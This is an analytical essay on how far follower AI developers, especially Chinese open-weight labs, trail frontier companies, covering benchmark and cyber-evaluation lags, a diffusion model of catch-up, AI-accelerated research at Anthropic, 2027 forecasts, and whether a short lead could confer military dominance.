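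The gap in points also suggests that four months is a somewhat low estimate. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The rise in the average lag from three months to four is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months. Epoch also revises old scores as new results come in, and the score for OpenAI's o3 rose from 144 to 147 between the two analyses.

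### Why public tests flatter followers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026. CAISI estimated the model was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results made it look about as good as models only two months old.

CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It assumes that a model of ability $\theta_i$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta_j$ with probability

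$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the scale it uses to report ability, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

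The size of the gap varies greatly between tests:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | public | 96% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | public | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | public | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | partly private | 46% | 79% |
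| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | private | 44% | 78% |

Developers can tune a model to a public test by training it on very similar tasks, or the test's questions may end up in the training data by accident. Private tests are harder to prepare for. But the hacking puzzles are public and still show a large gap, so tuning isn't the whole explanation. Both models also score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, which limits how large the gap between them can be there.

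A spring 2026 comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks found that open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The lag on each test was the time from when a closed model first passed a given score, such as 50 percent, to when an open model did. Some of the private tests were not fully private. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

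Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on cloud servers it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results.

CAISI found a shorter lag for the next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai had claimed a smaller gap, placing GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both released within the previous two months. On PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

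### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3

Followers used to be further behind. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a Chinese model took about 14 months to match it. In Epoch's October 2025 scores, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, has 125.5, slightly more than the 122.1 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model from each. They use different tests for each era because models eventually get nearly everything right on older tests.

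| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 to 20 months, depending on which GPT-3.5 release starts the clock |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

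They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era, which is a lot to infer from three eras, especially since they chose the models and tests themselves. Llama 3.1 scored 86 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, so an open model they didn't test may have drawn level earlier. The drop from 8.5 months to six is also considerably less than half.

Other evidence about the recent trend is mixed. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) saw a steady gap of about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine months. He was surprised it wasn't larger, given how much more the leading American companies can spend. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

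On hacking, however, the gap has clearly narrowed since 2023 and 2024, though whether it has narrowed since early 2025 depends on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on a simulated network. AISI had previously measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

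Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, seemed at first to have closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8, in a broader comparison of text answers, and cost 40 percent less.

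Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that the list had no tests of hacking or of work with very long documents, and little serious mathematics. scaling01, a pseudonymous commentator, used early results to estimate K3's score on Epoch's index and put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The same method gave 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gives more weight to short programming problems and office-style tasks.

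K3 did much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

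K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had first done so about three months earlier. By that standard K3 was about three months behind, but it was much less reliable than the best closed models, which now succeed in six or seven attempts out of ten.

Three months later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It uses the same base model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, and Moonshot deliberately weakened its ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it still did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 about four and a half months before K3.1 Pro. AISI concludes that the gap of four to seven months has broadly held, although open models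 have become much more capable.

### Old levels and hidden models

All of these figures are calendar lags, which are a poor guide to how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. Mythos Preview did not affect scaling01's estimate of K3's lag, because K3 was not close to matching it. An American model ten times better than Mythos would not have changed the estimate either.

scaling01 extended the trends of individual Chinese companies and projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would reach Mythos Preview's estimated level on Epoch's index in late December 2026. That is almost nine months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a plausible range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. On hacking, Moonshot seems to have reached that level near the fast end of the range. Its K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which is modestly better than Mythos Preview, on AISI's networks six and a half months after Mythos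 Preview appeared.

Even a forward-looking lag differs from Gan's catch-up time, because the leaders kept improving. A follower can match one leading model and still be well behind the best. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro caught up with one closed American model within 93 days but still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index.

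Release dates also don't show how long leaders have had their models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Mythos finished training in mid-February, Anthropic released Fable 5, the closely related model it sells to the public, 114 days later.

Followers hold models back too, but perhaps not for as long. scaling01 says American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly, and thinks this could add about a month to the real gap. If a leader holds back a finished model for four months and a follower holds back its own for one, a measured lag of five months is really eight. Epoch also warns that its index leaves out models without enough public results, and these can include a company's best model.

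The lags also don't measure cost. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. A customer with a lot of simple work may care more about the price difference than about a lag of several months.

### How far apart the leading companies are

The gaps between the leading American companies are smaller and harder to measure. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. It considered the model too good at hacking to release publicly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later, and within weeks AISI found the two models comparable. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6 percent, a difference too small to show which was better.

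But AISI had tested an early internal version of Mythos. The version that Anthropic's partners received was stronger, and it pulled ahead in AISI's tests for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The table combines those results with some of CAISI's.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-step network attack (AISI) | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 |
| Second simulated network (AISI) | 3 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 |
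| Turning known flaws into attacks (CAISI) | 57% | 41% |
| Hacking puzzles (CAISI) | 66% | 71% |
| Translating programs between languages (CAISI) | 80% | 78% |
| Science questions (CAISI) | 93% | 96% |

Mythos was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at long attacks and at exploiting known flaws. On the other tests, the two models were close or GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend, which would not have reached its score until November. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The gap between the two models was therefore about four months of progress at the trend's rate, although Epoch's ranges overlap (3 to 13 months ahead for Mythos and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5).

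A rival can therefore seem to have caught up with the leader because testers have an old version of the leader's model, or because the tests are too easy. Epoch notes that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the two models. The gap became obvious only when testers had harder benchmarks.

### Two refutations in one month

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ switches can be set to satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition is about three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on".

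Trying every setting takes up to $2^n$ attempts. Cleverer methods reduce this, but under the hypothesis, the worst-case time must still grow like $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero. The new algorithms take $2^{o(n)}$ steps, which eventually grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for any such $c$. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and they can no longer rely on it for this.

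OpenAI released its refutation on October 26 with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, so Anthropic didn't need OpenAI's published proof to make the discovery.

The two results also show that both companies had, at about the same time, unreleased AI that could solve a famous open problem, so neither was far ahead in this kind of mathematics. Benchmarks of their public models couldn't have shown that. But OpenAI may have had its solution for days or weeks before October 26, so we can't tell from the dates which company was first.

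Following became much easier once the result was public. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

### Copying or parallel discovery

When two companies produce similar systems within weeks, the second has usually not copied the first. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview in 16 days, and Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos. Both companies could draw on similar chips, staff and published research, and both were trying to improve their models at long programming tasks.

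The companies may still have shared ideas earlier. Lambert describes a Silicon Valley custom in which engineers chat with friends at other companies about their latest technical secrets. A company can pick up a useful idea this way and then do all the work of turning it into a model, which would look like parallel discovery from outside.

Chinese developers probably rely on both copying and their own research. Lambert notes that they openly build on each other's published methods, which lets improvements spread quickly among them. According to The Decoder, K3's weak hacking results lend some support to the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. This is plausible because Anthropic's public models block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would learn a lot about programming and much less about attacks. But the results could also be weak because Moonshot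 put little effort into hacking.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking after about the usual lag, even though Anthropic had not made the Mythos models widely available. This is some evidence that followers don't depend entirely on access to the leader's best model. The evidence is limited because Moonshot could have learned from Fable 5 instead.

The difference would matter a lot if a leader made a larger breakthrough and kept it secret. The follower in the earlier example is six months behind and gets only 2 of its 10 monthly points from its own research. If the leader stopped every leak, this follower would be more than 15 months behind a year later, while one that earned all 10 points itself would still be six months behind. If recent followers have mostly copied, a secretive leader may be able to get much further ahead than the lags measured so far suggest.

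If followers have mostly made their own discoveries, secrecy would do little to slow the closest rivals. How soon one of them succeeded would depend on how hard the breakthrough was to find. A rival with a 10 percent chance of finding it in any given month would need ten months on average, whether or not the leader told anyone. With a 2 percent chance, a single rival would need more than four years on average, but the first of five such rivals working independently would succeed after about ten months.

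The two refutations and the two hacking models probably make parallel discovery look more common than it is, because people remember them for coming so close together. Mathematicians had also stated the 3-SAT problem exactly, and a computer could check any proof. A company looking for a better way to build AI has no such exactly stated problem to solve. It may not know that a better method exists, and it has to run expensive experiments to test an idea. Two companies could easily be equally good at solving famous problems and still find the next major training method a year or more apart.

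## Whether AI-run research outpaces copying

AI that does research helps the leader find better methods sooner, but followers can also use AI for their own research and to work out what the leader did. People who expect rivals to catch up and those who expect self-improvement to end the race disagree most directly about which effect is stronger. Gan's model of a pause helps here because it separates a follower's own research from what it picks up from the leader.

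### How long a follower needs if the leader stops

In the simple version of the model, with own research at speed $a$ and a monthly diffusion share $\delta$, the gap $G$ shrinks like this once the leader stops:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(a + \delta G)$$

If the gap is $G_0$ when the leader stops, the solution is

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}$$

The follower draws level when $G(t)$ reaches zero. If $u = \delta G_0/a$ is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops, the catch-up time is

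$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}$$

We can compare this with the calendar lag. A follower that was keeping pace with the leader was gaining $a + \delta G_0$ points a month, so its lag was $L = G_0/(a + \delta G_0)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{T}{L} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

A follower that learns nothing from the leader has a ratio of 1, so a six-month lag takes six months to close. The ratio rises as the follower relies more on diffusion.

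Gan starts with a lag and a catch-up time and uses this equation to work out how much the follower must be copying. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12, the ratio is 2 and $u$ is about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies about 3.9 times as much of the follower's progress as its own research does, or about 80 percent of the total.

The result depends heavily on the lag. The AI Futures Project suggested a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months.

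| Calendar lag | Catch-up time | $u$ | Progress from diffusion | Share of gap closed each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 15.8 | 94% | 24% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.9 | 80% | 13% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 58% | 7% |

### When a follower can overtake

If the leader keeps gaining $g$ points a month, the gap approaches $(g - a)/\delta$. The follower therefore never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research does, but it passes a slower one if both continue for long enough. The diffusion rate affects the size of the gap but not which of them ends up ahead.

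In the example where the leader gains 10 points a month and the follower's own research adds 2, the leader could slow to 2 points a month and stay ahead. But its lead would shrink to almost nothing, and the follower could catch up almost immediately if the leader stopped.

The threshold is even lower in Gan's fuller model. At the same level of ability and on the same date, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Research speed in this model grows with the square root of compute, so the leader could cut the share of compute it spends on making models stronger from 50 percent to about 0.9 percent without losing its lead.

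AI-run research doesn't change who is ahead if it speeds up both sides' own research by the same factor. To overtake the leader, a follower with slower research needs a bigger speedup from AI than the leader gets, or a lot more compute.

### Which numbers are assumptions

The fuller model starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that the later AI does research ten times as fast as the earlier one with the same compute, and that compute doubles every six months. The 18 months between the two AIs, the lag and the catch-up time are all judgments by the AI Futures Project.

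Gan then chose the follower's own research speed and a diffusion rate of 10.6 percent a month so that the model would reproduce the lag and the catch-up time. The 81 percent figure for diffusion's initial share of progress follows from those choices, not from measurement. The 12-month catch-up time is also unmeasured, because no leading developer has stopped and let the others catch up.

The split between copying and research affects catch-up time a good deal. If the lag stays at six months but diffusion supplies only 41 percent of the follower's initial progress, catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6. If the follower in the original case has its diffusion rate halved instead, catch-up time rises to 14.9 months.

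In the model, a follower can also fall far behind in capability without falling further behind in time. If both sides go at full speed, the follower is only about 35 percent of the way through the 18-month stretch of progress when the leader finishes it. By then, the follower's time lag has shrunk from six months to about five, but the capability gap is roughly eleven times as large as at the start.

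In this model, better AI speeds up both sides' own research, but diffusion always closes the same share of the gap each month. People who argue about self-improvement disagree about whether that share would stay constant as AI improves.

### How much faster Anthropic is working

METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before is the best public evidence that AI has begun to accelerate AI research. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

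That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because the numbers for Anthropic's earlier progress were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

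The trend also depends on models that the public hasn't seen. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. The data no longer fit that pattern when the internal models are included.

The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and a lot of research isn't well specified. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

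METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half once we count the extra compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more compute. How much of the acceleration comes from AI and how much from compute matters for followers, because many of them can pay for good AI assistance but can't get the chips for experiments.

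Progress can also accelerate without self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Rivals copied that advance within months, so a period of faster progress doesn't necessarily leave them behind.

### What a doubling implies about the researchers

If AI really has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

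A model's ability depends on the amount of training compute and how efficiently the developer uses it. AI researchers mainly improve efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the pace of overall progress.

Finding those improvements takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, doubling the rate of improvement takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Cotra's estimate is about ten, which is very uncertain but close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

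Those reports may be too generous. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold rise in its engineers' code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic said in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

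### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's numbers a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 percent chance by November. The new estimate puts the real world five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario on this measure.

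The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

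METR's report was the biggest single influence on these forecasts, so they don't independently confirm its findings. They also show how much forecasts can change in a short time. Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the world was moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the new forecasts move in the right direction but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent.

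Lifland and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion before long. But they also think that if an American company soon builds a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the method used to train it, and possibly the weights as well.

### Google's slower picture

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI had automated some of the work, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

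The company's public position shifted within a few weeks. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. Either AI began to contribute much more in that time, or Kavukcuoglu was using a looser standard than the report. AI can contribute a great deal to a new model without noticeably speeding up its overall development.

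At the time of the October report, Google was also closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Mantell and Stewart put its Gemini 4 Argon at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. According to Decrypt, Google credited the result to more compute and organisational investment.

A company that reported no significant speed-up from AI got closer to one that was apparently moving twice as fast. A single release could easily be lucky, and Anthropic had stronger models that it hadn't released. But with the speed-up at its current size, a rich competitor can evidently still narrow the gap in other ways.

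### If followers speed up too

The usual reply to the self-improvement argument is that followers will have AI researchers too. We can test this with the same example, in which each month the leader gains 10 points, the follower's own research adds 2, and diffusion closes 13 percent of the gap. Suppose AI then doubles the leader's pace. The table shows where the gap eventually settles.

| What speeds up | Leader's monthly gain | Follower's own research | Share closed by diffusion | Gap settles at | Calendar lag |
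|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 points | 2 points | 13% | 60 points | 6 months |
| Leader's research only | 20 points | 2 points | 13% | 135 points | 6.8 months |
| Both sides' research | 20 points | 4 points | 13% | 120 points | 6 months |
| Both sides' research, and diffusion | 20 points | 4 points | 27% | 60 points | 3 months |

Better AI researchers barely help this follower, because it does so little research of its own. Faster diffusion helps it far more. If research and diffusion both double in speed, the gap in ability stays the same and the lag in calendar time halves.

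In the second row, the leader has doubled its speed and the follower has gained nothing from AI, yet the lag grows by less than a month. As long as diffusion closes 13 percent of the gap each month, the lag can't settle above 7.5 months, whatever steady speed the leader maintains. But this result depends on the follower copying more when there is more to copy. To hold the gap at 135 points, it has to absorb 18 points a month from the leader instead of 8.

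If the follower's engineers can absorb only 8 points a month no matter how much the leader discovers, the gap grows by 10 points a month indefinitely. The disagreement is therefore more about whether copying can keep pace with discovery than about how good the follower's AI researchers are.

Followers closer to the frontier do most of their own research, so their AI matters more. Their models are as good as the leader's were some months ago, and that lag matters when AI's benefit to research is growing fast. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. By then, a rival six months behind would only have the May speed-up, so the leader would progress about 40 percent faster even with equal staff and compute.

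The rival could avoid much of this disadvantage by buying access to the leader's public models, though it would still lack the internal ones. It would also need enough compute. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to run more of the best AIs on their own research, and thinks this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

The record so far suggests that followers have sped up too. Chinese developers' lag at hacking stayed at roughly four to seven months during 2026, while Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before. If followers had kept their old pace, a six-month lag would have grown to nine months within a year. But measured lags compare public models, so they wouldn't reveal a leader pulling ahead with models it hasn't released. They also don't show whether followers got better at research or simply had more to copy.

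### Copies that are already out of date

Kokotajlo argues that rivals won't copy fast enough, because spying, hiring and taking products apart happen at human speed. If the leader's AI makes progress 100 times as fast as people do, human engineers elsewhere won't reverse-engineer its products 100 times as fast. By the time they finish a copy, the leader will have something much better. DeepSeek's R1 came out 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. If OpenAI had been making progress at ten times its usual speed, it would by then have been about three and a half years of ordinary progress ahead of o1-preview.

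One objection is that the rivals' engineers will have AI to help them study the leader's product. That AI will start with clues the leader didn't have, such as the product itself and anything the leader has published. If AI makes inventing something 100 times faster, it isn't clear why it should speed up copying any less.

Kokotajlo accepts this if both sides have equally good AI, but the follower's AI is by definition worse. In the AI 2027 scenario, when the leader's AI is speeding up algorithmic progress a hundredfold, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. Its AI would make copying faster than it is today, but nowhere near 100 times faster. Even if copying took only a month or two, the result might be obsolete by the time it was finished.

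The argument that AI-run research outpaces copying is strong if the speed-up is very large and grows within a few months. It is much weaker at present. When the leader works at twice its old speed, a copy that takes four months to make is behind by eight months of ordinary progress, and a customer may still want to buy it.

How long copying helps also depends on what the follower copies. Stolen weights are useful immediately but soon go out of date, while a training method may stay useful for several generations of models, as reinforcement learning for reasoning has.

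AI-run research could also prevent some of the ways knowledge now leaks to competitors. If AI systems make most of the discoveries, fewer employees will know enough to help a competitor, and competitors can't hire the AI systems away with higher salaries. But a company that does its research with AI keeps much more of it in digital form, where a skilled hacker can copy it.

Kokotajlo's argument also depends on the leader continuing to accelerate. If an intelligence explosion slows down after a year because the remaining improvements are too hard to find, followers will eventually get AI that is nearly as good. The leader would then have to use its advantage before that happened.

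### What could slow the leader down

AI researchers still need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula that combines labour with compute for experiments. In this formula, if compute stays the same, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast. The formula may be too optimistic about the hundredfold case, because it implies that enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of experiments.

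AI could get around part of the shortage by choosing experiments better. Learning as much from half the compute would be equivalent to doubling the compute for experiments, which in the same formula makes progress about 1.4 times as fast.

AI that chooses better experiments wouldn't necessarily favour the leader. If the leader sold the same AI to its customers, a follower with a tenth of the compute could use it too, and would be as far behind in effective compute as before. If the leader kept a model with better judgment for itself, its advantage in effective compute would grow.

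Training also takes time, and a developer can't benefit from most software improvements until it has trained a model with them. In August, Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. If a large training run takes three months, an AI researcher that finds a better network design a day after the run begins may have to wait for the next run to use it. Improvements to later stages of training, such as reasoning, can take effect sooner.

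Waiting for training runs to finish slows both the leader and the follower, but a follower that learns about a new design only when the leader releases a model starts at least one run behind. It is therefore easier to stay close to a leader held back by training time, but still hard to catch up.

Diminishing returns favor the follower, because the leader has to find new improvements as the easy ones run out, while the follower can still use those the leader has already found. Cotra points out that AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at twice the old rate, because the number of human researchers isn't growing any faster than before. If AI stops improving quickly at research, the leader's progress should slow.

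According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR ruled them out.

### What someone would have to measure

We could settle much of this argument if we knew how much AI speeds up the leader, how much it speeds up the follower, and what share of the gap diffusion closes each month.

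METR has made a serious attempt to measure how much AI speeds up the leader's research, but it covered one company and had a wide margin of error. Repeating the measurement at Anthropic every few months would show whether the speed-up is growing. The test would have to include internal models and some research that has no clear right answer, and it would have to separate the effect of AI from that of extra compute for experiments.

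A study of the same kind is needed to measure the follower's speed-up, using the same tests over the same months. Google's report can't serve as that study, because "no significant acceleration" and "twice as fast" come from different companies using different methods. A study of Moonshot or DeepSeek would be more useful still, since the speed-up might be quite different at a company with a tenth of the compute. The study should also record how much of the speed-up came from the follower's own models and how much from models it bought from the leader.

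Diffusion is the hardest to measure. In principle, researchers could compare followers at different distances from the leader. Suppose one follower is 30 points behind and gains 6 points a month, while another is 60 points behind and gains 10. If they are otherwise alike, the extra 30 points of gap add 4 points a month, so diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap each month and each follower's own research adds 2 points. But real followers differ in compute, staff and access to the leader's models, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

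A better test would be to watch one follower for a year or so after the leader stopped releasing its best models. The more the follower's progress slowed, the more it had been relying on the leader rather than on its own research. Repeating the test as AI took over more of the follower's work would show whether AI was making the follower better at copying. Researchers could do this only if the leader let them test its unreleased models.

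## What a lead can be used for and how it affects caution

A lead gives the leader time to dominate its rivals before they catch up, if it chooses to. The leader might instead slow down to make its system safer, if it isn't too afraid that a rival will overtake it.

### How long a lead would have to be for dominance

Kokotajlo estimates that a lead of four months to three years could be enough, based on his view that a 30-year lead was decisive in the industrial era. But no country ever used such a lead to take control of the whole world. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that spies and imitators then had decades to learn from a whole economy, whereas a company can hoard its ideas more easily and its rivals might have only a few years or months to steal them. One reader replied that the European powers had come close to dominating the world with their technological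 lead.

By this calculation, a six-month lead would equal 30 years of industrial-era progress only if progress became 60 times as fast. METR found a speed-up of about twofold at Anthropic compared with the company's own recent past, and it applies only to AI.

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a short lead in AI could be militarily decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of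 two or three years could have the same effect. He thinks a few months might be enough if an intelligence explosion is rapid.

But the coalition's lead was in weapons it had already built and trained soldiers to use. A leader in AI would still have to turn its lead into weapons. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, unlike the countries most likely to compete over AI.

### Weapons and nuclear deterrence

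Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies changed military power. Ding and Dafoe doubt that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If the leader's AI designed a far better drone but factories needed 18 months to build enough of them, a rival six months behind in AI would have a similar design a year before the leader's fleet was complete.

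Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove this limit by producing billions of drones, but someone has to build those factories first. His stronger argument is that hacking could disable an opponent's forces without much manufacturing. A short lead could matter a great deal in hacking, although the defender would have AI looking for the same weaknesses.

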